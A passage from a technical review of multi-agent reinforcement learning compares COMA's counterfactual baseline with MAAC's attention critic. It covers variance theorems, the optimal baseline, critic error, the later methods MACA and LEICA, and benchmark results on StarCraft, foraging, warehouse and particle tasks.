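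This suggests that MAAC can do better than COMA even when the whole team shares one reward. But Su and Lu were comparing each method with its own modified version, using COMA to represent on-policy methods and MAAC to represent off-policy ones. MAAC's advantage on 3s5z could come from reusing experience, from its critic, or from both.

COMA's implementation can also change its results a great deal. In *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), a revised COMA's average win rate across 14 StarCraft maps was more than 200% higher than the original's. The biggest gains came from training on the whole batch at once and reusing some recent experience. Correcting the critic's inputs helped less than expected. A difference between COMA and MAAC in any of these papers could therefore reflect how much work went into COMA's training code.

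### Comparisons that are still missing

Researchers have mostly tested the two methods on different tasks. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), a survey of how papers in the field run their experiments, found that COMA was tested most often on StarCraft maps. It counted 11 uses of COMA on 2s3z, the most common map, and only six on Spread. MAAC appears more often on particle tasks. *Efficient Policy Generation in Multi-Agent Systems via Hypergraph Neural Network* (2022) retested MAAC and MADDPG on all three of Iqbal and Sha's tasks, and *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (2019) tested them on Cooperative Navigation. Neither paper included COMA.

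More recently, Zhao and Xie tested COMA on StarCraft maps, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested it on Spread, but neither comparison included MAAC. Scores from separate papers can't be combined either. COMA scored about −1,177 on Spread with four agents in the 2025 benchmark, while Iqbal and Sha's COMA+SAC scored −1.89, so the two papers evidently use different reward scales.

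None of these studies ran the following combinations:

- **MAAC without the counterfactual baseline.** This would show whether separate credit for each agent adds anything once the critic has attention. Zhao and Xie compared baselines only with their own attention critic.
- **MAAC with a single critic, or COMA with a critic for each agent and shared training.** Either would help to separate the number of critics from the way they combine information.
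- **Joined inputs with MAAC's shared training.** MADDPG+SAC trains its critics separately, so its losses to MAAC could come from that as well as from its inputs.
- **COMA+SAC and uniform attention in teams of four and twelve.** These would show whether COMA's critic also deteriorates in larger teams, and whether learned weights are needed to prevent it.
- **MAAC against MAA2C or MAPPO on Iqbal and Sha's tasks.** Their experiments included no method with a centralised critic and a shared advantage.
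- **Rover-Tower with one reward for the whole team.** Adding up the four pairs' rewards would give COMA the kind of reward it was designed for. Three quarters of the terms in each agent's reward would then come from pairs it can't affect, and an exact counterfactual baseline would cancel them. MAAC's critics would have to predict the results of all four pairs, so attending to one partner would no longer be enough.

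## Whether the counterfactual baseline removes enough noise

Iqbal and Sha used the counterfactual baseline in every method they trained with soft actor-critic, so we can't tell from their scores whether it helps. The main argument for the baseline is that it reduces noise without changing the average update, which can be tested mathematically. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), Kuba, Wen and colleagues worked out how much noise teammates add to an agent's updates, how much of it COMA's baseline removes, and which baseline would leave the least. They assume exact critics and agents that observe the full state, so their results don't account for critic errors or the bias of state-only critics.

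### Noise that grows with the team

The analysis starts from two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient, both without a baseline. The centralised estimate, $g_C^i$, multiplies the gradient of the log-policy by the joint Q-value. The decentralised estimate, $g_D^i$, uses the local Q-value, which has already averaged over the teammates' actions. Lyu and colleagues had shown that the centralised estimate is at least as noisy, and Kuba and colleagues put a limit on the difference:

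$$\operatorname{Var}[g_C^i] - \operatorname{Var}[g_D^i] \;\le\; \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \neq i} \epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\, \frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

- $B_i$ is the greatest length that the gradient of agent $i$'s log-policy can have.
- $\epsilon_j$ is the largest counterfactual advantage, positive or negative, that agent $j$ can have in any state. It measures how far $j$'s exploration can move the team's result.
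- $\epsilon$ is the largest $\epsilon_j$ in the team, and $n$ is the number of agents.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Dividing by $1-\gamma^2$ adds up the noise from all the steps of a game, which multiplies it by about 50 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

In the coin game, the true difference equals this limit. Each teammate's choice moves the reward half a point above or below its average, so $\epsilon_j$ is 0.5, and $B_i$ is also 0.5. The game has one round, so there are no later steps to add. With 101 agents, this gives 100 × 0.5² × 0.5² = 6.25, and each extra agent adds 0.0625. In the box example, the limit for A is 16 but the true difference is 2. The extra noise can therefore grow in proportion to the number of teammates, but the theorem does not prove that it always does.

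In their proof, Kuba and colleagues split the joint advantage into one term per agent. When both agents lift the box, the team earns 10 points, 6 more than its average. A's lift raises the expected reward from 4 to 8, and B's lift then raises it from 8 to 10, so the terms are 4 and 2. (Starting with B gives 1 and 5.) Each term averages to zero given the choices before it, so the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the joint advantage. Kuba and colleagues show that this variance can't exceed the sum of the variances of the agents' counterfactual advantages. In the box example, the joint advantage has a variance of 24, while the counterfactual advantages have variances of 20 for A and 8 for B, which sum to 28.

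For COMA's estimate, the limit no longer depends on the number of agents:

$$\operatorname{Var}[g_{\text{COMA}}^i] - \operatorname{Var}[g_D^i] \;\le\; \frac{(\epsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Only agent $i$'s own $\epsilon_i$ and $B_i$ remain. This is the best theoretical support for COMA, but the comparison is uneven because COMA's estimate has a baseline and the decentralised one doesn't. The remaining term can also be large. Kuba and colleagues describe an agent that can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action, which makes that agent's advantage very large.

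### What remains in the box example

In the box example, the counterfactual baseline lowers the variance of A's update from 2 to 1 compared with the shared advantage, but raises B's from 2.24 to 3.52.

B's own exploration causes the increase. The gradient of B's log-policy is 0.2 when it lifts and −0.8 when it rests, larger in magnitude for resting because B rests less often. When A lifts, B's advantages of +2 for lifting and −8 for resting therefore produce updates of 0.4 and 6.4. Both updates make lifting more likely, but the second is sixteen times as large, and which one occurs depends only on B's random choice of action.

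The noise grows relative to the signal as the policy settles. If A always lifts and B lifts 99% of the time, B's average update is about 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1. Foerster and colleagues attributed COMA's steady training to advantages that shrink towards zero as a policy settles on one action, but only the favoured action's advantage shrinks. The advantage of the rare alternative approaches −10, so sampling that action still produces a large gradient.

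A's remaining variance of 1, by contrast, comes entirely from B, because A's update is 2.5 when B lifts and 0 when B rests, whatever A does. COMA's baseline has removed the changes in the overall level of reward that B causes, but the value of A's lift still depends on B. No baseline can remove that variation; only a local critic can, by averaging over B's choice before the update.

### The baseline with the least noise

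Kuba and colleagues separate the variance of an update into three parts, which come from the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. The baseline affects only the last part. With the state and the teammates' actions fixed, that part is a quadratic function of the baseline $b$, so it has a single lowest point:

$$b^*(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2 \big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2 \big]}.$$

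COMA's baseline weights each Q-value by the action's probability. The optimal baseline also weights it by the squared length of the action's gradient, so rare actions count for more. Like COMA's, it doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so it leaves the average update unchanged.

When A lifts, a baseline of $b$ makes B's update $0.2(10-b)$ if B lifts and $0.8b$ if B rests. The optimal baseline is 2, which makes the two updates equal, so B's own choice adds no noise. When A rests, every Q-value is 0, so the optimal baseline is also 0. These baselines cut the variance of B's update to 0.64, all of which comes from A's choice. For A, which lifts half the time, the optimal baseline is the same as COMA's.

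| Baseline | Variance of A's update | Variance of B's update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.96 |
| Shared (always 4) | 2 | 2.24 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 3.52 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.64 |

A further theorem explains every row. For a given state and set of teammates' actions, the extra variance from using some other baseline $b$ is

$$(b - b^*)^2 \;\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2\big].$$

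When A lifts, COMA's baseline for B is 8, which is 6 above the optimum. The average squared gradient is 0.16, so this adds 6² × 0.16 = 5.76 to the variance. A lifts half the time, so the average addition is 2.88, and the unavoidable 0.64 brings B's total variance to 3.52. Using no baseline gives B a lower variance, 0.96, because most outcomes in this game have zero reward and 0 happens to be closer than 8 to the optimum of 2. Adding 100 points to every outcome would raise that 0.96 to about 1,633 and leave the other rows unchanged.

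Kuba and colleagues also give a general bound on this extra variance. For COMA it is at most $(\epsilon_i D_i)^2$, where $D_i$ is the maximum length of the log-policy's gradient with respect to the outputs of the policy network's last layer. With no baseline, the bound has an additional term, $D_i^2\,[\beta/(1-\gamma)]^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest possible reward at one step. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 times that reward. COMA's baseline therefore lowers the worst-case bound, although in a particular game it can produce more variance than using no baseline.

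The exact formula is expensive for a neural network, whose gradient may have around 10,000 components for every action. Kuba and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the last layer's outputs instead, which has one component per action. For a policy that chooses among discrete actions by softmax, the weight of an action is then proportional to

$$\pi_i(a_i)\Big(1 + \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')^2 - 2\pi_i(a_i)\Big),$$

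which needs only the probabilities and Q-values that COMA already computes. With B's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula simply swaps them.

Their own numerical case has three actions, one common and two rare, with the teammates' actions fixed. The third action is rare and very good:

| Action | Probability | Q-value | COMA's advantage | Weight in optimal baseline | Advantage with optimal baseline |
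|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | −9.7 | 0.14 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −10.7 | 0.43 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | +88.3 | 0.43 | +56.3 |

COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal one is about 43.7. The variance is 1,321 with no baseline, 1,020 with COMA's (the paper gives 1,015 because of a small error in its working) and 673 with the optimal one. The optimal baseline makes the rare action's advantage smaller and the common action's larger, which reduces the total noise because the common action has a small gradient.

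The optimal baseline also makes the advantage less meaningful. COMA's advantage compares an action with what the agent usually achieves, so it averages to zero over the agent's choices. With the optimal baseline, the average in this example is −32, and the agent receives a strongly negative value 90% of the time. These values still produce the right update on average, but they can't be read as the agent's contribution to the team. COMA's baseline was designed to measure that contribution, which is a different goal from reducing noise.

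### StarCraft with the optimal baseline

Kuba and colleagues put the optimal baseline into the original COMA code, changed nothing else, and trained both versions with five random seeds on three easy StarCraft maps (3m, 8m and 2s3z). The new baseline made training steadier and raised rewards on all three. They reported learning curves but no table of final scores. They left out the harder maps because COMA does badly there, so the experiment shows that own-action noise holds COMA back on tasks it can already learn, but not whether removing the noise would make COMA work on harder ones.

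On four hard maps, Kuba and colleagues used PPO instead and compared the optimal baseline with a shared state value. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had tested an individual baseline inside PPO. The optimal baseline did better on three of the maps, raising the win rate on one of them from zero to 90%. However, the version with the shared state value was not standard MAPPO. Both versions needed a critic for Q-values, so Kuba and colleagues replaced MAPPO's usual state-value critic and dropped its multi-step sum of temporal-difference errors. They also set the clipping range to 0.2, which Yu and colleagues found was often too loose for teams.

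In PPO, the choice of baseline can change the average update as well as its noise after the first pass over a batch. This is because whether clipping stops an update depends on the sign of the advantage, and a different baseline can reverse that sign. Better PPO scores from a different baseline therefore don't prove that lower variance was the cause.

Kuba and colleagues measured noise directly, by how much the length of the gradient varied during training. The optimal baseline reduced this variation by two thirds on a map with three agents, by about 40% on one with 27, and by only about 9% on a simulated running robot whose six joints were separate agents. They conclude that the baseline becomes more effective as teams grow, but these three figures don't show such a trend. The theory also gives little reason to expect one, since the difference in noise between COMA's baseline and the optimal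 one comes from the agent's own action.

### Errors in the critic

All these theorems assume exact Q-values, and a better baseline doesn't correct the critic's errors. Suppose that B rarely rests, so the critic has little training data on resting and estimates its value while A lifts as 5, when the true value is 0. The estimated gap between B's two actions is then 5 instead of 10, and B's average update is half what it should be. If the estimate were 12, B would learn to rest. COMA's baseline and the optimal one give the same wrong average update, because the error is in the difference between the two actions' values, which no baseline can change.

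The shared advantage avoids this error in a one-round game. It subtracts a state value from the reward the team received, so a wrong state value adds noise but doesn't change the average gradient. In longer games, every method here relies on estimates of future reward, but a state-value critic has far fewer values to learn than a critic for joint actions.

Castellini and colleagues make the counterfactual comparison on rewards instead of Q-values, because the targets for rewards don't move during training. In the one-round box example, their formula is the same as COMA's, so B's variance would still be 3.52. Their method therefore addresses critic error but not the noise from the agent's own exploration, while the optimal baseline does the reverse.

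In longer games, the remedy also leaves out an action's delayed effects, which COMA's Q-values include. At each later step, an agent's difference reward averages to zero over its own choices, so adding up these rewards gives an action credit, on average, only for its immediate effect.

### Safe but inferior joint actions

Another explanation for COMA's poor results is relative overgeneralisation, the tendency to settle on actions that are safe with almost any partner. Zhao and Xie repeat this suggestion from a 2022 paper on SHAQ, another credit-assignment method.

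The Climb Game is a direct test of the counterfactual baseline. The agents earn 11 if both pick their first action, the best pair, but a mismatch can earn them −30. Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. COMA gives agent 1's first action an advantage of +17.3 when agent 2 picks its first action, −24.3 when agent 2 picks its second, and −1.7 when agent 2 picks its third. The average is −2.9, so agent 1 learns to avoid its half of the best pair. If agent 2 picks its other two actions equally often, agent 1's first action has the highest expected reward only once agent 2 picks its own first action about 65% of the time.

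The shared advantage gives exactly the same average. So with an exact critic, relative overgeneralisation should hurt COMA about as much as it hurts MAA2C, and it can't explain why COMA does worse.

The benchmark results are consistent with this. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms on the game, which was played 25 times per episode. The best possible score is 25 × 11 = 275, and a pair of agents that settles on the outcome worth 7 scores 175. COMA averaged 185, while most of the others scored 175. With five seeds, COMA's average would fit one run that found the best outcome, three that settled on 7 and one that settled on 5. One lucky run is not evidence that COMA solves the problem, but the result is evidence against COMA suffering from it more than the other algorithms do.

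The game also has only nine joint actions, and the agents observe the same thing at every step, so the critic has very little to learn. COMA's failures on harder StarCraft maps are therefore more likely to come from critic error, noise in its agents' exploration, or both. No experiment has measured the two separately on those maps.

### Baselines that average over several agents

Later methods have done more to replace COMA's version of counterfactual credit than to support it. Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, keeps COMA's baseline as one of three. They argue that different rewards take different numbers of agents to earn. For example, one robot can carry a backpack, but a fridge may need three. COMA's baseline varies only one agent's action, so it can't credit a group for a joint effort.

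MACA's baseline for agent $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$b_i = \psi_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi}[Q] + \psi_2\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}[Q] + \psi_3\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{C_i} \sim \pi}[Q].$$

The first average is over every agent's action, as in MAPPO's shared baseline, and the second is over only agent $i$'s action, as in COMA. The third is over the actions of a group, $C_i$, which contains agent $i$ and every teammate whose attention weight exceeds a threshold. MACA calculates these weights from observations alone, so the group doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, and the baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

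The weights $\psi$ are positive, add up to 1 and vary with the state. The policy gradient can't train them, so Zhao and Xie use an evolutionary search that favours the settings after which the team's return improves most. In the box example, the best mixture for B puts three quarters of the weight on the shared baseline and the rest on COMA's. This gives B a variance of 2.08, slightly below the shared baseline's 2.24 but well above the optimal 0.64.

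Kuba and colleagues treat the gap between an ordinary average and the optimal baseline as a source of avoidable variance, whereas Zhao and Xie count it as a strength of their method. As training goes on, the average usually lies above the optimal baseline, which makes it an "optimistic" baseline, a kind that research on single agents had linked to better learning. For instance, when A lifts, a baseline of 8 gives B an advantage of +2 for lifting instead of the +8 that the optimal baseline would give, so B commits less quickly to what it already does. However, COMA's baseline is optimistic in the same way, and COMA still performed poorly in Zhao and Xie's tests.

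Those tests used five maps from the original StarCraft benchmark and six from SMACv2, a newer version that randomises the units and their starting positions. All the methods used MAPPO's training framework. Depending on the map, MACA won 63% to 100% of battles, MAPPO won 40% to 99.5%, and COMA won 0% to 7%. MACA's lead over MAPPO was largest on SMACv2, at 21 to 35 percentage points. On three simpler particle tasks, MACA clearly led MAPPO only on Spread.

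To find out which baselines mattered, Zhao and Xie removed them in turn. The table gives the percentage of battles won on two maps, with standard deviations over five seeds:

| Baselines used | 5m_vs_6m | Protoss, 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0 ± 2.0 | 75.8 ± 3.9 |
| Shared and group | 78.1 ± 1.9 | 61.9 ± 6.7 |
| Shared and COMA's | 75.0 ± 1.8 | 52.5 ± 6.0 |
| Group and COMA's | 70.0 ± 4.7 | 65.0 ± 7.6 |
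| Shared only | 79.2 ± 3.0 | 55.8 ± 15.2 |
| Group only | 70.6 ± 1.9 | 59.2 ± 11.7 |
| COMA's only | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 0.3 ± 0.9 |

The evidence for COMA's baseline is mixed, although Zhao and Xie conclude that all three baselines are essential. Adding it to the shared and group baselines together raised the win rate by 9 points on one map and 14 on the other. Adding it to the shared baseline alone lowered the win rate slightly on both maps, and adding it to the group baseline alone made no clear difference. Individual credit assignment does not easily explain why COMA's baseline helped only when both others were present. Part of the gain may come from giving the evolutionary search a third baseline to adjust.

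The near-zero scores in the last row should also be interpreted with caution. MACA's critic ends in a linear layer that takes a summary of the state together with the agents' action probabilities, so the averages can be computed exactly with little compute. If the layer adds the contributions of the two inputs, as the paper's formula suggests, the estimated difference in value between two of an agent's actions is the same in every state, whatever its teammates do. COMA's advantage consists entirely of such differences, so this critic would be particularly bad for it. A version with a more flexible final layer won 84% and 65% on the two maps, but Zhao and Xie tried it only with all three baselines. The critic can't fully explain the near-zero scores, because their version of COMA without attention did just as badly on 5m_vs_6m.

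### A counterfactual bonus

In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) make the comparison in the reward instead of the advantage. Their method, LEICA, trains a team to cope with opponents whose strategies change from one battle to the next. It adds a small individual bonus to the team's reward, then trains the agents with MAPPO.

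The bonus depends on the parts of the game that the team's actions change at once, such as its units' positions and the enemy's health. For each agent, a learned model predicts how much its action will change these features. LEICA then subtracts the average change over the actions the agent might have taken:

$$\Delta_i = \big|\hat{S}(a_i) - S\big| - \mathbb{E}_{a_i' \sim \pi_i}\big[\,\big|\hat{S}(a_i') - S\big|\,\big],$$

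where $S$ contains the current features and $\hat{S}(a_i)$ the predicted next ones. The bonus is a weighted sum of these differences. The weights favour features that affect the opponent's later behaviour or the critic's estimate of the team's future reward.

LEICA's subtraction has the same form as COMA's, but its model receives only agent $i$'s action. COMA holds the teammates' actual actions fixed, while LEICA's model averages over what teammates usually did in similar situations during training. Like a local critic, it avoids the noise that comes from conditioning on teammates' choices. No baseline could remove this noise from A's update in the box example. However, the comparison can't show whether an action suited what the teammates were doing at that moment.

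Kim and colleagues tested LEICA in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark. In the medium-sized test, teams trained against ten combinations of opponent strategy and starting distance, then faced both those ten and five new ones. LEICA won 76% of battles in the familiar combinations and 55% in the new ones, compared with 54% and 20% for MAPPO. Removing the bonus lowered LEICA's win rates to 59% and 28%. Keeping the bonus but removing the subtraction lowered them to 29% and 17%, below MAPPO's.

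That collapse shows how much the subtraction matters here, but probably for a different reason than in COMA. A bonus for every change encourages agents to seek situations where they can keep causing changes, even if this delays victory. After the subtraction, the expected bonus at every future step is zero under the current policy, so agents gain nothing by prolonging the battle. COMA doesn't have this problem because its baseline changes only the learning signal, not the reward.

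LEICA supports comparing an action with its alternatives, but not using that comparison to divide the team's reward. Every agent still receives the full team reward, and the counterfactual comparison affects only a bonus with a weight of 0.03. Kim and colleagues did not test COMA, so their results don't show whether a critic that holds teammates' actions fixed would have done better or worse.

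## How COMA and MAAC fare across wider benchmarks

If critic errors and exploration noise hold COMA back, it should do worst where rewards are rare and the critic has little to learn from. The large benchmarks cover enough kinds of task to check this. However, the two broadest, from 2020 and 2025, include COMA but not MAAC, so they provide no comparison between the methods.

### What the tasks require

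*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of 14 battles against the game's scripted AI. A separate agent controls each of a team's 2 to 27 units. An agent can see up to a distance of nine but shoot only up to six, so it has to move before it can attack. To win, a team usually has to concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die. Some battles need a particular tactic, such as "corridor", where six units have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies can't surround them. The team earns frequent rewards for damage, kills and winning, scaled so that the best possible total is about 20.

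In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and a group can pick up the food only if the agents' levels add up to at least the food's level. For example, agents of levels 1 and 2 can collect level-3 food only together. Collecting all the food earns a total reward of 1. In the strictest versions, the whole team must collect each piece of food together.

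Rewards are much rarer in the robot warehouse. Each robot sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. It has to find a requested shelf, load it and carry it to a workstation, and only the delivery earns a point. The robot must then return the shelf to an empty space before it can fetch another. Robots can also block each other in the narrow aisles.

Overcooked and Pressure Plate have sparse rewards too. In Overcooked, two cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, often in a kitchen where they get in each other's way. In Pressure Plate, a locked room opens when an agent stands on the right plate, and the team has to open several rooms in sequence to reach a chest.

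### COMA's first results on SMAC

Samvelyan and colleagues compared COMA with methods that learn action values from stored games, including QMIX and independent Q-learning (IQL). In IQL, each agent learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. They also tested a simple script that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy, even if the agents can't see it. The table gives the percentage of battles won. Map names list the units, so 3s5z has three stalkers and five zealots on each side.

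| Map | COMA | IQL | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 64 | 99 | 85 | 43 |
| 2s3z | 43 | 75 | 99 | 90 |
| 1c3s5z | 31 | 21 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 7 | 34 | 97 | 12 |
| 3s5z | 1 | 10 | 97 | 42 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 1 | 49 | 70 | 0 |
| Average of all 14 maps | 18 | 31 | 65 | 19 |

COMA won no games on the other seven maps, and its average was slightly below the script's. IQL, which has no centralised critic, beat COMA on eight maps and lost to it on one.

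Samvelyan and colleagues took the results as a sign that off-policy value learning needs less experience than on-policy policy gradients. Their training schedule makes this plausible. The value-based methods, including QMIX, made an update after every game, using 32 games drawn from the latest 5,000. COMA updated its actors once every eight games, using only those eight, and then discarded them. Over the same number of games, QMIX made eight updates using 256 stored games in total.

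The comparison is a weak test of counterfactual credit assignment because it included no on-policy method with a shared advantage. COMA's low scores could come entirely from training on each game only once.

### The 2020 benchmark

Papoudakis and colleagues made the missing comparison by testing nine algorithms: COMA, MADDPG, MAA2C, MAPPO, IA2C, IPPO, IQL, VDN and QMIX. They used 25 tasks, made up of six small matrix games, four particle tasks, five SMAC battles, seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks. They trained each algorithm five times per task, with a different random seed each time.

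Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many steps to offset the off-policy methods' advantage of reusing experience. COMA, MAA2C and the PPO methods trained for 40 million steps on SMAC and the warehouse and 20 million on foraging and the particle tasks, while off-policy methods had 4 million and 2 million. They consider this fair when the simulator is reasonably fast, since on-policy methods need more steps but not necessarily more time. But simulation speeds vary widely. At the speeds they measured, 20 million steps of a foraging task take about an hour to simulate on one processor core, while 40 million steps of the SMAC task "corridor" take about 28 hours.

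The table compares COMA with the two shared-advantage methods that have a centralised critic. The scores are average returns at the best point in training. All three methods used parameter sharing, except in the column where COMA used separate networks for each agent.

| Task | COMA | COMA, separate networks | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3s5z | 18.90 | 19.55 | 19.95 | 20.39 |
| SMAC, 2s_vs_1sc | 11.04 | 18.48 | 20.20 | 20.25 |
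| Foraging, 2 agents, small grid, all food needs both | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, large grid | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Warehouse, Tiny 2p (2 robots) | 0.48 | 1.46 | 8.38 | 21.16 |
| Warehouse, Tiny 4p (4 robots) | 1.16 | 1.48 | 32.50 | 49.42 |

Outside the matrix games, MAA2C scored higher than COMA on all 19 tasks. Even IA2C, which has no centralised critic, beat COMA on 18 of them. All three methods are on-policy and trained for the same number of steps, so COMA's inability to reuse experience can't explain the difference.

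The exception was 3s5z, where COMA's return of 18.90 wasn't significantly different from the best, MAPPO's 20.39. However, returns overstate how well a losing team did, because it still earns points for damage. COMA won 81% of its battles on 3s5z, compared with 96% for MAPPO and 99% for MAA2C. On "corridor", COMA won none but still had a return of 7.75.

### How tuning and parameter sharing affected COMA

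Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm on one task from each group and used those settings for the rest of the group. For SMAC they tuned on 3s5z, the only SMAC task on which COMA was competitive. COMA may therefore need to be tuned for each task, although every other algorithm was also tuned on 3s5z.

The hyperparameter search may have helped COMA little on the other groups of tasks. For foraging, the search used a three-agent task on which COMA's final score was 0.08, and for the warehouse it used Tiny 4p, where COMA scored 1.16. If nearly every setting fails, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, and the best-scoring setting is unlikely to be a good choice for other tasks. MAA2C could learn these tasks, so its scores were a better guide to which settings worked. Every algorithm went through the same search, but it probably helped MAA2C more than COMA.

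A change in settings can also make COMA worse. On 2s_vs_1sc, a battle for two agents, it won 98% in 2019 but 34% in 2020, despite the larger budget. The 2020 figure's 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 41 points suggests that some runs learned to win and others didn't. Part of the gap arises because the 2019 figure is a median of five runs and the 2020 figure is a mean. For example, three runs at 98% and two at zero would have a median of 98% and a mean of 59%. But with a mean of 34%, most of the 2020 runs can't have come close to 98%.

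Averaged over the nine algorithms, parameter sharing improved returns in every group of tasks except the matrix games, but COMA did better with separate networks on 16 of the 19 larger tasks and worse on only two. In foraging with two agents who see only nearby squares, for example, separate networks raised its score from 0.45 to 0.92. This fits the suspicion, from Iqbal and Sha's experiments, that COMA's single critic is a weakness. However, the agents also stopped sharing an actor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

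The results with separate networks also suggest that the need for joint action doesn't explain COMA's foraging scores. With separate networks, COMA nearly solved both two-agent tasks, even though neither agent can pick up any food alone and, as in the box example, COMA gives no learning signal when only a joint change could help. It failed on larger grids, where some food needs only one agent but agents come across food less often.

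### A noisy advantage and rare rewards

Papoudakis and colleagues attribute COMA's poor results to very high variance in the counterfactual advantage, which they report as an observation without measurements. High variance is consistent with the theory that COMA leaves an agent's own exploration noise in the update. But errors in the critic would also make the advantage erratic, and final scores can't separate the two causes.

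On the warehouse task Tiny 4p, the five algorithms that learn action values all scored below 1.2, with COMA the best of them. The four whose critics estimate only the value of the situation all scored above 26. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that large networks covering everyone's observations and actions need more frequent rewards to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because IQL has no such network and also failed. However, IQL and the other off-policy methods trained for only a tenth as many steps as COMA. COMA had the full 40 million, so shorter training can't explain its low score.

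The way COMA uses rewards may be part of the problem. MAA2C's advantage includes the reward the team has just received, so the first lucky delivery immediately reinforces the actions that led to it. COMA's advantage contains only differences between the critic's estimates, so a delivery can't influence the actors until the critic has learned that the robot's action was worth more than the alternatives. Before that, the true differences between actions are tiny and the advantages are mostly critic error. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, but it would account for why COMA comes close to the best on 3s5z, where almost every shot earns points, but learns almost nothing in the warehouse.

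### The 2025 benchmark

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven algorithms on harder versions of foraging, the warehouse and Spread, and added Overcooked, Pressure Plate and three games played from images. Every algorithm had the same number of steps within each task, so on-policy methods no longer had a larger budget. They used the code's default settings for COMA, MAA2C, MAPPO and QMIX.

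| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8×8 grid | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30×30 grid | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, few requests | 0.02 | 6.87 | 17.10 |
| Overcooked, cramped room | 0.20 | 286.80 | 280.00 |
| Overcooked, cooks in separate areas | 0.10 | 487.80 | 0.30 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −4,392 | −282 | −136 |

COMA never scored above 0.03 on the seven foraging tasks or the three warehouse tasks. It did no better in Overcooked, and it scored far below both shared-advantage methods in Pressure Plate. Papadopoulos and colleagues rank it among the weakest algorithms overall.

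Some of these failures are weak evidence about counterfactual credit. MAPPO also scored almost nothing in the Overcooked kitchen where the cooks work in separate areas, although MAA2C, which uses the same kind of advantage, did very well there. In a third kitchen, no algorithm learned to deliver soup reliably. When rewards are this rare, a method can fail simply because its agents never find one.

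The warehouse results also weaken the idea that learning action values requires frequent rewards. QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, averaged 11.73 with four robots, though its runs varied widely. COMA's poor results there must come from something more specific than learning action values, such as how its critic learns them or how its actors use them.

COMA did badly in foraging and the warehouse in two benchmarks with different settings, so one unlucky choice of settings is a less likely cause. But the two benchmarks are not fully independent. Samvelyan and colleagues released COMA in a code library called PyMARL, Papoudakis and colleagues extended that library, and Papadopoulos and colleagues extended it again. A weakness in the original code could have affected all three sets of results. This is a real possibility, since a revised COMA had already more than tripled the original's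 average win rate on 14 StarCraft maps.

### Why COMA's ranking changed on Spread

COMA's best results in 2025 were on Spread, the particle task in which agents cover landmarks. In 2020, it was far behind MAA2C on that task.

| Benchmark and team size | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 3 agents | −204 ± 6 | −130 ± 2 | −134 ± 3 |
| 2025, 4 agents | −1,177 ± 33 | −1,190 ± 100 | −971 ± 124 |
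| 2025, 5 agents | −2,003 ± 51 | −2,313 ± 222 | −1,910 ± 43 |
| 2025, 8 agents | −6,249 ± 45 | −5,962 ± 66 | −5,926 ± 38 |

With five agents, COMA was 13% better than MAA2C, but that lead is uncertain. The 2025 ranges are 75% confidence intervals, while the 2020 ranges are 95% intervals. If Papadopoulos and colleagues computed the 2025 intervals in the usual way from five runs, the 95% range for MAA2C would be about ±460, and COMA's lead of 309 could be chance. The more reliable finding is that COMA was roughly level with MAA2C in 2025, after being 57% worse in 2020.

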